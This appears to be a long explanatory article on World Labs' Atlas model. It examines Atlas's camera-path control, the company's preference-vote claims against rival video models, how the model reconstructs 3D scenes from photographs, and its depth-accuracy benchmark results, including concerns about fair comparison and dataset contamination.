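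This suggests that a model given camera poses won't necessarily attend to the right places. But the version with ordinary attention was an existing video model that was briefly trained further. Atlas was trained with poses as an input from the start, so it may have learned to find the matches much better.

To measure path error, Yang and colleagues used software to estimate the camera's path from each finished video. They then shifted, rotated and resized that path to fit the requested one as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance between the two. Resizing removes the problem of scale described above, but it also means a system can score well even if its path has the right shape but the wrong size.

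They compared SPARC with seven other systems, not including Atlas. They also sent the camera around closed loops in 50 scenes and measured how closely the picture matched a reference image when the camera returned. A similarity of 1 means that two images are identical. These are some of their results:

| System | Path error (lower is better) | Similarity on first return | Similarity on second return |
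| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPARC | 0.090 | 0.566 | 0.548 |
| SPARC, fast version | 0.076 | 0.549 | 0.533 |
| Lyra 2 | 0.196 | 0.424 | 0.372 |
| UCM | 0.357 | 0.542 | 0.501 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 1.566 | 0.266 | 0.201 |

Lyra 2 made good-looking images but gradually drifted off the path. UCM was nearly as good as SPARC at recovering a scene on the first return, but it followed the path less accurately. Even SPARC's scores are well below 1, though this measure is sensitive to small shifts, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the furniture has changed.

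The fast version uses distillation to cut denoising steps from 50 to 4. Together with the restricted attention, this reduces the main network's running time for 72 frames from 2,436 seconds to 45.5 on one GPU with 96 GB of memory. That is about 1.6 frames a second, roughly a tenth of Frameboy's top speed, though the comparison is rough without details of Frameboy's hardware and resolution. The fast version lost little accuracy on return and followed the path slightly better. Frameboy could therefore be fast without losing much quality, but World Labs would need to publish similar measurements to show this.

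*WorldForge V2* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) controls the camera more directly. It estimates the depth of an input image or video, then moves the pixels to where they would appear from the new camera position. This leaves holes where the original camera couldn't see, and an existing video model fills them.

Inserting the moved pixels directly into a video that is still partly noise can leave visible seams, because the two parts carry different noise. Song and colleagues instead insert the pixels into the model's current prediction of the clean video, then add noise to the whole result. The basic method needs no extra training. They also offer a small add-on that improves camera control and can learn from footage of a single scene.

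Both systems can handle motion. WorldForge V2 can change the camera's path in an existing video while the people or objects in it keep moving. The bullet-time examples for Atlas seem to avoid such motion. Yang and colleagues trained SPARC only on motionless scenes, but they can make an object move by selecting it and shifting its matches along a chosen path. This lets the user direct the object much as they direct the camera.

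SPARC and WorldForge V2 rely on separate models to estimate depth. Yang and colleagues call this SPARC's main limitation because it takes extra computation, and suggest that a single model could learn the geometry and generate the video, as Atlas already does.

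## Does Atlas follow a camera path better than other video models?

World Labs reports that third-party raters preferred Atlas to five other video models at following a camera path. In each trial, Atlas and a rival each made a video from the same single image, using one to three standard film moves, such as a pan, a truck (sliding the camera sideways) or a crane shot (raising or lowering it). Raters then judged which video followed the intended path better. According to World Labs, 75% of raters chose Atlas over MiniMax H3, 81% over Google's Gemini Omni Flash, 86% over Happy Horse 1.1, 93% over FLUX 3 and 94% over ByteDance's Seedance 2.5.

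These are large margins, but Atlas and its rivals received very different instructions.

### Camera poses against words

World Labs gave Atlas the path as exact camera poses, its native format. The other five models don't accept poses, so World Labs described the path in their text prompts using standard cinematic terms.

Words like these don't specify how far the camera should move or turn. Suppose the intended path slides the camera 1.5 metres to the right and then turns it 40 degrees to the left. The prompt might be "truck right, then pan left". A model could satisfy that prompt by sliding the camera only 50 centimetres and turning it only 20 degrees, without following the intended path.

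World Labs says it used text because text is the most common way to describe camera motion to a video model. It also acknowledges that better prompts, or "creative multimodal prompts", might help some of the other models.

This is a reasonable defence if the question is which product a filmmaker should use. Someone who would otherwise type "crane up, then pan left" will probably get closer to the intended shot by giving Atlas a camera path. The test supports the claim that exact camera input works better than a description in words. It doesn't show that Atlas beats other models that accept camera paths, because World Labs didn't include any. Such models already existed, including GEN3C from 2025, whose released code Chen and Ding ran in their own experiments.

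### How much difference does a camera input make?

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Orbia*, compared 27 models, not including Atlas. Nineteen accept camera poses or movement commands, and the other eight work from an image and a text prompt. Lu and colleagues translated the same camera paths into whatever form each model accepts. They then used software to estimate the camera's path from each finished video and scored how well it matched the request, with 100 as the best score. These are some of the results:

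| Model | How it receives the path | Camera-control score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lyra 2 | Poses or commands | 81.6 |
| SolarWM-H3 | Poses or commands | 79.9 |
| GEN3C | Poses or commands | 75.5 |
| Genie 3 | Poses or commands | 55.3 |
| HY-WorldPlay | Poses or commands | 45.3 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Text | 43.2 |
| MiniMax H3 | Text | 32.5 |
| Astra | Poses or commands | 28.5 |

The models with camera or movement input averaged 57.3 and the text-prompted models averaged 32.5, so a model with such an input would usually beat a text-prompted one, whether or not it was Atlas. But scores in the first group range from 28.5 to 81.6, and World Labs' test doesn't show where Atlas would fall in that range.

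SolarWM-H3 appears to be a version of MiniMax H3 trained to take camera commands. Both have 33 billion parameters, and Chen and Ding cite the SolarWM paper for a camera-controlled model they call MiniMax-H3-33B. If they are the same base model, the extra training and the camera input raised the score from 32.5 to 79.9. Much of Atlas's advantage over MiniMax H3 could then come simply from having a camera input.

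World Labs says Atlas's advantage grows as camera paths become more complex, but gives no figures. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in other models. In short videos where the camera moved forward and back, text-prompted models averaged 44.1 and the others 62.4. The averages fell to 13.0 and 53.2 when the camera circled an object, a movement that is especially hard to describe in a sentence.

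However, the rivals rank differently in the two tests. Seedance 2.5 had the best camera control of the eight text-prompted models in *Orbia* but did worst against Atlas in World Labs' test. MiniMax H3 did best against Atlas but scored 11 points below Seedance in *Orbia*. The tests used different images, prompts and paths, so both results may be right. This difference is a reason not to treat World Labs' percentages as a ranking of the rivals.

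### Showing a model the move

In *PROWBench*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried something close to the multimodal prompts that World Labs mentions. They built animated scenes in a 3D engine and rendered each one as a rough video, with coloured boxes in place of people and vehicles. The video followed the planned camera path, showing a model how the view should change.

Two general-purpose models, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.5, received this video as a reference and a text prompt, but no camera poses. Four models that accept camera input received the exact path. On 40 five-second clips, MiniMax H3's camera direction was off by an average of 3.4 degrees and Seedance's by 3.6. Three of the camera-input models were off by 1.8 to 2.8 degrees, and the fourth by 9.4. MiniMax H3 had the smallest position error of the six. On a measure that combines direction and position, MiniMax H3 and Seedance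 were about even with the best three camera-input models.

Seedance 2.5 lost to Atlas in 94% of votes when it was given only a text prompt, but it can follow a camera path fairly well when given a rough video of the move. That video needs to show enough scenery. Huang and colleagues tested this with LynnReal-Omni, a model built on MiniMax H3. Its direction error was 6.9 degrees when the rough video showed only boxes, and 3.3 degrees after they added the ground, the sky and half of the background objects.

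A user with a single photograph has no 3D scene to render, so World Labs couldn't simply have copied this method. It could have estimated the photograph's depth and moved the pixels to match each camera position, as Song and colleagues do in WorldForge V2. Huang and colleagues also made the starting images for these 40 clips with MiniMax H3, which may have helped that model. Their results were much worse for longer videos of 30 seconds, where the five models they tested with rendered references had average direction errors of 23 to 42 degrees.

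### What the percentages leave out

World Labs hasn't published the number of trials, raters or votes, or any margins of error. If a share p of n independent votes goes to Atlas, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 √(p (1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for the 75% result against MiniMax H3 would be 8.5 percentage points with 100 votes and 2.7 with 1,000. Atlas would be clearly ahead in both cases. But with 100 votes per rival, the 6-point difference between the MiniMax and Gemini results would have a margin of error of 11.5 points, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

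Votes on the same pair of videos aren't independent. Suppose 50 people each rate the same 20 pairs. If the rival model's camera goes the wrong way in one pair, nearly all 50 will vote for Atlas. With a correlation of 0.3 between votes on the same pair, the 1,000 votes give only as much information as about 64 independent ones, and the margin of error rises from 2.7 to 10.6 percentage points. The number of images and paths therefore matters more than the number of raters.

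Ties could change the result much more. Suppose that out of 100 votes, 30 favour Atlas, 10 favour the rival and 60 are ties. Atlas scores 75% if the ties are left out, but 60% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model. World Labs doesn't say whether raters could choose a tie or how it would have counted one.

It also doesn't explain how raters learned what the intended path was. If they saw only a written description, they couldn't tell whether the camera had moved the right distance. SiliconANGLE called the evaluation blind, meaning raters didn't know which model made each video, but World Labs' post doesn't mention this.

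The published votes concern only camera movement, so Atlas could have won them with worse-looking videos. Raters may also have favoured a sharper or smoother video even though they were asked about the path. *WorldReward* (2026) separates these judgements better. Its benchmark contains 760 pairs of videos, with both videos in a pair made from the same image, caption and camera path, and people judged control, appearance and motion separately.

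Human raters can be reliable judges of how well a video follows a camera path. Lu and colleagues showed 20 people the requested path along with the videos and let them declare ties. Their rankings agreed closely with the software's, although they covered only six models. But a preference vote only ranks the videos, so a rival that is 2 degrees worse in every video could lose as many votes as one that is 40 degrees worse.

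### Measuring the path itself

A more informative test would measure path error, as Yang and colleagues did for SPARC. Lu and colleagues calculate separate errors for the camera's direction and position:

rotation error = (1/N) Σ angle(R_k, R̂_k)

translation error = (1/(N L)) Σ ‖ s ô_k − o_k ‖

The index k runs over the N frames. R_k and o_k are the requested camera rotation and position, and hats mark the values estimated from the video. L is the length of the requested path, and s is a single scale factor for the whole video. The angle between two rotations is arccos((trace(R_kᵀ R̂_k) − 1) / 2), which is how far one camera would have to turn to match the other.

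If a user asks for a steady 40-degree pan and the model turns the camera only 30 degrees, the rotation error grows from 0 to 10 degrees and averages 5. If the camera should slide 2 metres and its position is off by 10 centimetres on average, the translation error is 0.05.

*Autoregressive View Model* (2026) combines errors in camera direction and position into one score, which falls to zero when either error is too large. It scales the position error so that a camera that never leaves its starting point has an error of about 0.5, the cutoff for a score of zero. A model therefore can't score well by pointing the camera in the right direction without moving it. The paper adapts these measures from WorldScore, a 2025 benchmark co-authored by Fei-Fei Li of World Labs.

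The scale factor s accounts for unknown scale, a problem *AnyCam* (2026) also describes. Like the resizing in the SPARC tests, it hides errors in the path's total length. Testers could avoid this by giving Atlas several photographs with known poses and fixing s at 1.

Averages over a whole path can also hide failures. Chen and Ding found that several models followed turns of about 2 degrees per step but barely responded to sudden jumps. For commanded jumps of 51 to 110 degrees, most of the existing models turned by a median of only 1.6 to 11.7 degrees. Atlas takes a separate pose for each image, so a good test would include jumps as well as smooth moves.

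A test of camera control should include long videos, because control tends to get worse as a video goes on. In minute-long *Orbia* videos, SolarWM-H3's control score fell from 91.9 in the first five seconds to 64.5 in the last five. World Labs doesn't give the length of the videos in its test, so the result may not apply to the one-minute videos it advertises.

Comparing models requires giving each one the same camera path in the form it was designed for. *WanderBench* (2026) does this for eight models, converting one set of camera movements to each model's input format and frame rate. *World in World* (2026) estimates the camera paths in the generated videos with two programs, which makes errors in either one easier to notice. *WorldCrafter* (2026) compares its own models with eight other camera-controlled models, using 725 videos from each.

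Even these measurements aren't precise enough to test "pixel-perfect" control. Huang and colleagues ran their pose-estimation software on the engine's own renders, where the true path is known, and its estimates were off by 1.1 to 2.7 degrees. In a 1440p frame with a 60-degree view, 1.1 degrees is about 43 pixels. Testers could check individual pixels by rendering a computer-made scene from each pose and comparing those renders with Atlas's output, only on surfaces visible in the input images.

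### Outside tests

As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a camera-control test of Atlas. *Orbia* and *PROWBench* both date from October, when only selected partners had access to the model. World Labs repeated the "pixel-perfect" claim when it announced Frameboy in November, but gave no new measurements.

The general release has made independent testing much easier because the Viewfinder app can render video along camera paths that users choose. *Orbia*'s public test set has 480 short cases, each with a starting image, a caption and a list of camera poses. Atlas accepts all three, so researchers could compare it directly with Lyra 2, SolarWM-H3 and the other models that already have scores.

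## How does Atlas turn photographs into a 3D scene?

To build a 3D scene, Atlas estimates the distance to everything in the photographs, turns the pixels into points in space and generates whatever is missing. The scene has to look right from anywhere a viewer might go, including places where nobody took a photograph, whereas a video only has to look right along its camera path.

### Why a few photographs aren't enough

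Two photographs from known poses can fix a point's depth. If two cameras face the same way and one is a distance b to the side of the other, a point that shifts by s pixels between the images has a depth of

λ = f b / s

where f is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 20 centimetres apart, a one-pixel mistake in measuring the shift moves a point 2 metres away by about 2 centimetres and a point 10 metres away by about 50. Placing the cameras further apart reduces the error, but then the photographs have less in common.

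The formula only works if software can find the same point in both images, which is hard on a blank wall, where every spot looks like its neighbours. It can't give the distance to a surface that appears in only one photograph, and it provides no information about surfaces that appear in none. With three photographs of a house, much of the building appears in only one of them or in none.

The camera poses are often unknown too, which is why photographs of a real place need to overlap. Suppose n photographs all show the same m points. Each photograph gives two coordinates for each point, so there are 2nm measurements. The unknowns are six numbers per camera and three per point, minus seven, because photographs alone can't determine where the whole scene is, which way it faces or how big it is. Solving for everything requires

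2nm ≥ 6n + 3m − 7

For two photographs, this means m must be at least 5. In practice, software uses hundreds of shared points because some matches will be wrong. Two photographs with nothing in common have no shared points, so they don't determine one camera's position relative to the other. Johnson mentioned the need for overlap in johnsutor's Hacker News thread, but he didn't say whether Atlas or separate software predicts the poses.

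### Earlier methods

Photogrammetry, the traditional method, matches distinctive details, such as the corners of windows, across many photographs. The software then adjusts its estimates of each camera's position and orientation, and of the 3D points, until each point projects as closely as possible to where it appears in the images. This can be very accurate, but it leaves holes wherever the software can't find matches.

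World Labs co-founder Ben Mildenhall and his colleagues introduced NeRF in 2020. Its neural network takes a position and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To calculate a pixel's colour C, the program samples points along the line of sight and blends them:

C = Σ Tᵢ αᵢ cᵢ, with Tᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of sample i and αᵢ is its opacity, which the program calculates from the density. Tᵢ is the fraction of light that gets past the samples in front. Training adjusts the network until the blended colours match the photographs. Gaussian splatting, introduced in 2023, uses the same blending formula but replaces the network with coloured blobs that a computer can draw much faster.

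A scene can match the photographs and still have the wrong shape. With only a few photographs, training can place a coloured haze just in front of each camera that reproduces its picture perfectly but looks like nonsense from anywhere else. Both methods therefore usually need many photographs. They also have to start training again for each new place, as *A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) points out.

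These methods often work together. fVDB's software guide *Reconstructing a Gaussian Splat Radiance Field and High Quality Mesh* starts with drone photographs, their known camera poses and a sparse set of points. It fits splats to the photographs, then turns the splats into a triangle mesh.

Newer networks such as MASt3R and DepthAnything v3 learn from many scenes and predict geometry for a new one without fitting a model to it. Because their training includes many rooms, they can make a good estimate of where a blank wall is. Atlas combines this ability with an image generator.

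### From pixels to points

Atlas starts with photographs and their poses, and predicts a depth map for each photograph. Solving the pinhole formula for X then turns each pixel into a point in space:

X = Rᵀ (λ K⁻¹ (u, v, 1) − t)

K⁻¹ turns the pixel into a direction, λ sets the distance, and R and t convert the resulting point from camera coordinates to world coordinates.

If a camera is at the origin and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pixel 250 to the right of the image centre, with a depth of 2 metres, becomes the point (0.5, 0, 2). From a second camera 20 centimetres to the right, the same spot appears 150 pixels from the centre. If Atlas again predicts a depth of 2 metres, the formula gives the same point for both photographs.

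If Atlas predicts 2.2 metres for the second photograph, the formula gives (0.53, 0, 2.2). The merged point cloud then contains two copies of the same surface, about 20 centimetres apart. Pose errors cause similar misalignment. If a camera's rotation is off by one degree, a point 5 metres away moves by about 9 centimetres.

Other models that rely on this step have the same weaknesses. *Pixal3D* (2026) reports that small mistakes in the image, such as an inaccurate outline around an object, grow into visible flaws when the model projects them into space. According to *Building Rome from a Single Image* (2026), errors in estimated depth and focal length can give a scene the wrong scale or misplace parts of it.

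World Labs says Atlas combines the depth maps into one reconstruction but doesn't explain what it does where the maps disagree. The open-source tool starst3r offers one approach. It takes the points that MASt3R predicts for each photograph, drops those below a confidence threshold, merges the remaining points from all the cameras and creates splats for further refinement.

### Filling the gaps

The merged points cover only what the photographs show. To extend the scene, Atlas generates images and depth from new camera poses, and the same formula turns those pixels into points. According to World Labs, this is how Atlas builds a full 3D world from a single image. If the input is a video of a real place, Atlas predicts the depth of every frame, so it usually has less of the scene to generate.

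The generated views have to agree in shape as well as appearance. In comparisons from *Building Rome from a Single Image*, Lyra 2 produced plausible images, but the geometry was often noisy and distorted, probably because the frames were inconsistent with each other. Lyra 2 followed camera paths very well in *Orbia*, so good camera control doesn't guarantee good geometry.

Researchers have tried to build this agreement into their models. *WorldBridge* (2026) generates a single compressed representation and decodes it into images, depth maps and camera rays, so the colour and shape of a table come from the same representation. *PixWorld* (2026) combines clean photographs with noisy placeholders for the missing views and produces splats for the whole set in one pass. Its training compares images rendered from those splats with real images, which pushes the model towards a scene that looks right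 from every viewpoint. Atlas generates its outputs one at a time, so their consistency depends on how well it uses the earlier ones.

The last step turns the points into splats. A sensible starting size for each splat is the gap between neighbouring points. For a surface facing the camera, this gap is λ / f, or 2 millimetres at a depth of 2 metres in the example above. Conventional software then adjusts the splats until they reproduce the input images. World Labs doesn't say whether Atlas fits splats this way or uses a network to predict them directly.

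### What Atlas recovers and what it invents

In a World Labs demonstration, Atlas's output became more accurate as the team added photographs. From one ground-level photograph of a garden, Atlas generated an aerial view in which the garden was accurate but the rest was invented. When the team added a photograph of the cottage next door, the garden and cottage were both accurate, but the house to their left was still invented. World Labs says the entire scene was accurate after the team added a third photograph, of the house.

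Not everything in that last view can be called "accurate", because Atlas had to infer any parts that cameras on the ground don't see, such as the top of a flat roof or the far side of a chimney. Some of these guesses are safe. If the front slope of a roof is visible, the back slope probably looks much the same. But if the owners had built an extension behind the house, Atlas would have had no information about it.

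In the company's other example, the team gave Atlas between two and twenty-five ground-level photographs of Stanford University's Main Quad, beginning with the grassy main entrance and ending with the mosaics on the front of Memorial Church. Atlas then generated flights far above the campus. The mosaics are a useful detail because nobody could guess their design from a photograph of the lawn.

But people have photographed the Main Quad many times, and Atlas's training data may include some of those pictures. If Atlas correctly generates a roof that the input photos don't show, it could be drawing on those pictures rather than reconstructing the roof from the input. A private house or a newly finished building would be a better test, because photos of it are less likely to be in the training data.

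*WorldSculpt* (2026) independently supports the general claim that a model has less to invent when it has more views. Given one view of an object, the paper's model roughly matched a specialised single-image model, and it did better with more views. With 16 views, hiding up to half of the object in each one made little difference, because another view usually showed the hidden part. Models that used one view got much worse when part of the object was hidden. These tests used single objects, which are easier to photograph from all sides than a campus.

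World Labs says two or three images are typically enough for a faithful reconstruction. Zhang, who tried the released version for the Chinese outlet ifanr, reports a limit of 64 inputs in Viewfinder, fewer than the model itself can use. The photographs' coverage matters more than their number, since even sixty pictures of the front of a house don't show the back.

### Visible surfaces or a complete scene

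A Hacker News user asked whether Atlas could reconstruct separate parts of a place and leave a "fog of war" between them, like the unexplored areas of a strategy game map. Johnson replied that Atlas can work in different modes.

The mode that predicts depth only for the input pixels would leave areas the photographs don't show blank. For example, a sofa photographed from the front would have no back, and there would be a hole in the floor behind it. In the other mode, Atlas also generates the hidden areas and joins everything into a continuous scene. World Labs' accuracy figures for 3D reconstruction come from predicting points for input pixels, so they don't measure the generated areas.

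Even with hidden surfaces left out, the 3D scene is still partly guesswork. If only one photograph shows the sofa, Atlas takes the sofa's colour from that photograph but estimates its distance from what it learned in training.

Researchers at World Labs have also worked on a compromise between estimating depth and generating complete 3D shapes. Zhang, El Banani and colleagues, including Mildenhall and fellow co-founder Christoph Lassner, describe it in *World Tracing*, a technical report from June 2026. They explain that depth estimators stay faithful to the photograph but stop at the visible surface, while shape generators often fail to line up with it. Their model predicts six points for each pixel instead of one. For a pixel on the sofa, these might include the front of the backrest, its rear surface and the wall behind.

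World Labs hasn't said whether Atlas uses this technique. *Building Rome from a Single Image*, which presents a competing method, found that *World Tracing* often produced noisy or incomplete geometry around object edges and hidden areas.

Objects in the Atlas launch demos may have had similar gaps. A commenter in johnsutor's thread said that a drum set and a vending machine looked like flat layers that a visitor couldn't walk around. The commenter asked whether this was a basic limitation of the approach, but got no reply.

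### Film, games and design

For an imaginary place, a plausible guess is often enough. A film director who wants an abandoned hotel needs a corridor that suits the scene and stays the same between shots, whether or not it matches a real one. One filmmaker who tried Marble liked it because it provided a consistent 3D set for planning a shoot.

World Labs also suggests using Atlas to scout camera positions for a film. This is riskier if the crew will shoot at a real location, because Atlas might show space for a camera behind a sofa where there is actually a wall. The crew can still use the scene to compare ideas, but someone should photograph that spot before they book the location.

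Game designers can use a generated scene to try out the mood and layout of a level. Mistakes matter less because the scene doesn't have to match anything, though characters still need solid surfaces to stand on. If an invented doorway is in the wrong place, the designer can move it or generate another version.

Architects and interior designers often also need exact sizes. One user in the Hacker News thread wanted to specify walls measuring 8 by 5 feet and hang paintings of known sizes. Another, who develops a design app for phones, asked for surfaces that users could edit by changing their dimensions, which splats and ordinary meshes don't allow. Neither user got an answer. Atlas could help a client choose between two kitchen styles, but a builder would still need a measured drawing.

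The size of a 3D scene has to be checked separately from its proportions. According to World Labs' documentation, Marble exports splats in arbitrary units and supplies a factor for converting them to metres. If that factor is 5% too high, an 8-foot wall comes out nearly 5 inches too long. Measuring one real wall would be enough to correct the overall scale, but not to fix a room with the wrong proportions.

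### Surveying and evidence

Filling in unseen surfaces is risky when someone needs to know what is actually there. World Labs lists inspecting progress on a construction site among the uses of Atlas. If the photographs show a new staircase from below but not the landing at the top, a model trained mostly on finished buildings might add a handrail that nobody has installed. The inspector needs to see a gap where the photographs show nothing, so the visible-surface mode is the better choice.

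Another Hacker News user asked whether Atlas could replace photogrammetry when accuracy matters, since photogrammetry is slow and needs many images. Nobody from World Labs replied. Atlas could be useful for a quick preview, but a surveyor needs to know the size of the error at each point, which a splat scene doesn't provide.

Another commenter worried that police and prosecutors would use Atlas to make convincing crime-scene videos that were "pure fabrication". Someone replied that the defence should show the jury the same video with the lead prosecutor as the culprit. A mostly accurate reconstruction is a harder problem. If Atlas reconstructs a room from real photographs but invents the view from a witness's window, jurors may trust that view because they recognise the room.

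In *World Model News* (February 2026), a researcher at Starling Lab, a Stanford and University of Southern California project, described walking through a 1930s Dorothea Lange photograph in Google's Genie 3. Nothing in the result distinguished the original photograph from the scenery the model had added. The article, which appeared seven months before Atlas, said Genie 3, Marble and Tencent's HunyuanWorld all lacked provenance metadata, which records where a file's contents came from.

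Such metadata could label a whole Atlas scene file as AI-generated, but an inspector would need labels on individual parts of the scene to know which wall is real. World Labs doesn't mention any such labels in its posts about Atlas and the real-time version.

It is technically possible to mark at least which surfaces are visible in the photographs and which are hidden. In the public demo of *World Tracing*, Zhang and colleagues keep the photograph's colours on the visible layer and fade the deeper layers to grey. Software could do something similar for an Atlas scene by projecting each splat into every input photograph and comparing its depth with that photograph's depth map. If the depths match in at least one photograph, the surface is visible in that photograph. If the splat is behind the visible surface or outside the frame in every photograph, Atlas invented it.

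The program could save the result as an extra value for each splat in a PLY file, one of the formats that Viewfinder exports. It could also record how many photos show each surface, because a wall that appears in five photos is much better established than one whose distance Atlas estimated from one.

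## How accurate are its 3D reconstructions?

In World Labs' own test on seven public datasets, Atlas placed points in 3D more accurately on average than five open-source models built for reconstruction. Each model took a set of photographs with their camera poses and predicted a 3D point for every pixel. Atlas's average error was about 2.5%, or about 10 centimetres for a wall 4 metres away.

This kind of percentage is an absolute relative error, or AbsRel. For a depth map, the formula is

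AbsRel = (1/N) Σ |d̂ᵢ − dᵢ| / dᵢ

N is the number of pixels with a known depth, dᵢ is the true depth of pixel i and d̂ᵢ is the model's prediction. World Labs scored 3D points instead of depths and doesn't give its formula. The natural equivalent divides the distance between the predicted and true points by the true point's distance from the camera, so it also counts sideways errors. If a point 4 metres away ends up 10 centimetres too far back, the error is 0.025. If it is also 7 centimetres too far to the left, the error is about 0.031.

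Dividing the error by distance lets testers average results from a tabletop and a street. An error of 1% is 5 millimetres for a toy half a metre away and 30 centimetres for a car 30 metres away.

World Labs ran all five rivals itself instead of copying their published scores. Two of them matter most here. Pi3X can use camera poses, and World Labs supplied them. VGGT-Ω, a model from the University of Oxford and Meta, came out in May 2026. These are the errors in thousandths, so 25.3 means 2.53%:

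| Dataset | Contents | Atlas | Pi3X with poses | VGGT-Ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DTU | Small objects | 8.6 | 11.1 | 9.7 |
| ETH3D | Indoor and outdoor scenes | 9.3 | 18.7 | 11.4 |
| KITTI | Streets filmed from a car | 60.0 | 60.2 | 101.4 |
| NRGBD | Computer-generated rooms | 6.5 | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 7-Scenes | Real rooms | 37.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |
| Tanks and Temples | Buildings, rooms and large objects | 42.4 | 42.4 | 40.2 |
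| ScanNet | Real rooms | 12.4 | 15.7 | 36.6 |
| Average | | 25.3 | 28.7 | 36.4 |

The other three models averaged 34.7, 39.3 and 47.7.

### Where the lead comes from

Atlas's average error is 12% lower than Pi3X's, a difference of 1.4 centimetres at 4 metres. About two thirds of that lead comes from the ETH3D and NRGBD datasets, where Atlas's error is half of Pi3X's. The two models are practically tied on KITTI and Tanks and Temples.

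A plain average gives the most weight to the datasets with the largest errors, and KITTI alone accounts for a third of Atlas's total error. *LoopVGGT* (2026), a paper on improving existing reconstruction models without retraining them, instead averages the percentage improvement on each dataset. By that method, Atlas's error is 21% lower than Pi3X's and 27% lower than VGGT-Ω's. The plain average therefore understates how well Atlas did against its closest rival.

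The order of the models below Atlas is less certain. VGGT-Ω came fourth of the six models, mainly because it did badly on KITTI and ScanNet. Without those two datasets, Atlas is still first with an average of 20.9, but VGGT-Ω moves up to second with 23.4, ahead of Pi3X with 25.0.

VGGT-Ω's high error on ScanNet is odd, because *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ScanNet among the model's training data. *OmniVGGT* (2026) reports that ScanNet's reference depth is noisy, with uneven walls and floors, which worsens a model's score even when its depth maps look reasonable. But World Labs tested Atlas and Pi3X on the same dataset, and their errors were less than half as large, so noise alone probably doesn't explain VGGT-Ω's score.

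### Who could use the camera poses

VGGT-Ω had less information than Atlas. Wang and colleagues designed it to take only images and return a depth map and a camera pose for each one, so it can't use poses that the user already knows.

Atlas and Pi3X received the camera positions, but VGGT-Ω had to estimate them from the pictures. This put VGGT-Ω at a considerable disadvantage, because depth calculations depend on where the cameras were.

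A one-degree error in a camera's direction moves every point sideways by about 17 thousandths of its distance from the camera, which is more than the 11 thousandths between VGGT-Ω's average error and Atlas's. Wang and colleagues found that VGGT-Ω estimated cameras very accurately on NRGBD, with a score that works out to an average error of about 0.3 degrees. Even that is enough to move a point by 5 thousandths, which is more than Atlas's lead of 4 thousandths on NRGBD.

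The poses could therefore account for much of Atlas's lead over VGGT-Ω. World Labs doesn't say whether it reduced this disadvantage by combining VGGT-Ω's depth maps with the true camera poses. Even if it did, VGGT-Ω would have had to estimate the depths without knowing where the cameras were.

Pi3X is the fairer comparison as long as it used its camera poses well, which isn't guaranteed. *SpatialArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without known camera poses, using an F-score that runs from 0 to 1 and rewards surfaces that are both accurate and complete. The poses raised MapAnything's score from 0.264 to 0.746 on ETH3D, but lowered the score of DA3-NGL, a version of Depth Anything 3, from 0.667 to 0.222 across several datasets.

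Chen and colleagues concluded that these models tend to follow extra information even when it conflicts with the photographs. The conflict can come from a simple difference in format, such as when one program stores the conversion from world to camera coordinates and another uses the reverse. Pi3X has a similar weakness. When the researchers gave it depth measurements for 7-Scenes, the average distance between its reconstruction and the true surface rose from 24 centimetres to 20.5 metres.

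Pi3X's results in World Labs' test show no such collapse. A smaller loss would be harder to notice, and World Labs could rule it out by also publishing Pi3X's scores without poses.

World Labs trained Atlas from the start with a camera pose for every image. Wang and colleagues found that supplying camera information during a model's initial training often made it worse, even when they hid the information at random. Adding it during fine-tuning worked well in early experiments. Atlas's scores suggest that supplying poses from the start can work in a large enough model or with a different design.

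The comparison didn't include the strongest version of VGGT-Ω, which has 10 billion parameters, ten times as many as the public version. Wang and colleagues report that its depth errors were 9 thousandths on ETH3D and 7 on NRGBD, about the same as Atlas's 9.3 and 6.5, from images alone. Their test measured depths instead of points and may have used different photographs, so these figures are only roughly comparable. World Labs claims only to beat the best open-source models, and the larger VGGT-Ω isn't in the public code repository.

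### The retrained VGGT-Ω

A week after the Atlas launch, VGGT-Ω's developers replaced the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's trained weights) that other researchers should use for benchmarks. In the model's code repository, facebookresearch's *vggt-omega* (2026), they labelled the original 512-pixel checkpoint "no benchmarking", though they still recommend it for everyday photographs.

On 8 September, they released a checkpoint from a new training run to "address a potential concern with the original checkpoint". They asked researchers to use it for future comparisons on the benchmarks in their paper. World Labs had published its results on 1 September, so it must have tested older weights.

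facebookresearch didn't specify the concern in that announcement. The most likely problem is contamination, which means that some of the test data was also in the training data. A contaminated model can still work well on a user's own photographs, but its benchmark scores may be too good because it has seen some of the answers.

If that is what happened, World Labs' test overstated VGGT-Ω's accuracy. The paper's benchmarks include three of World Labs' seven datasets: 7-Scenes, NRGBD and ETH3D. Atlas beat the original VGGT-Ω on all three, so a version without the contamination would probably have lost by at least as much. The contamination would not weaken Atlas's win, but it could change which rival comes second, because VGGT-Ω's place ahead of Pi3X depends on its good results on ETH3D and NRGBD.

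World Labs hasn't said whether Atlas trained on any of the seven datasets, all of which were public. It describes the training data only as "a large diverse corpus of multimodal data". ETH3D and NRGBD are the most important to check because they account for most of Atlas's lead over Pi3X. If Atlas had seen those scenes and their true depths in training, its low errors on them would partly reflect memorization.

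Chen and colleagues looked for this kind of overlap in published papers and training code for the models in *SpatialArena*. They excluded two datasets from their ranking because several models had trained on the test scenes or on scenes that might overlap with them. Outsiders can't do the same for Atlas without a list of its training data.

Researchers still use the old VGGT-Ω. *LoopVGGT*, which appeared in November, reports results for the original 512-pixel checkpoint. The replacement works at 416 pixels, so switching to it could change a score even on a dataset that was never contaminated.

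### How scoring choices change the result

World Labs says it used the same protocol for every model, but it doesn't say how many photographs each scene had, whether it ignored distant points, or how it matched the scale of each model's reconstruction to the real scene. These details can change the results.

Without known poses, models such as VGGT-Ω may get a scene's scale wrong. Testers therefore fit the prediction to the true measurements before calculating the error, and different ways of fitting can give very different scores.

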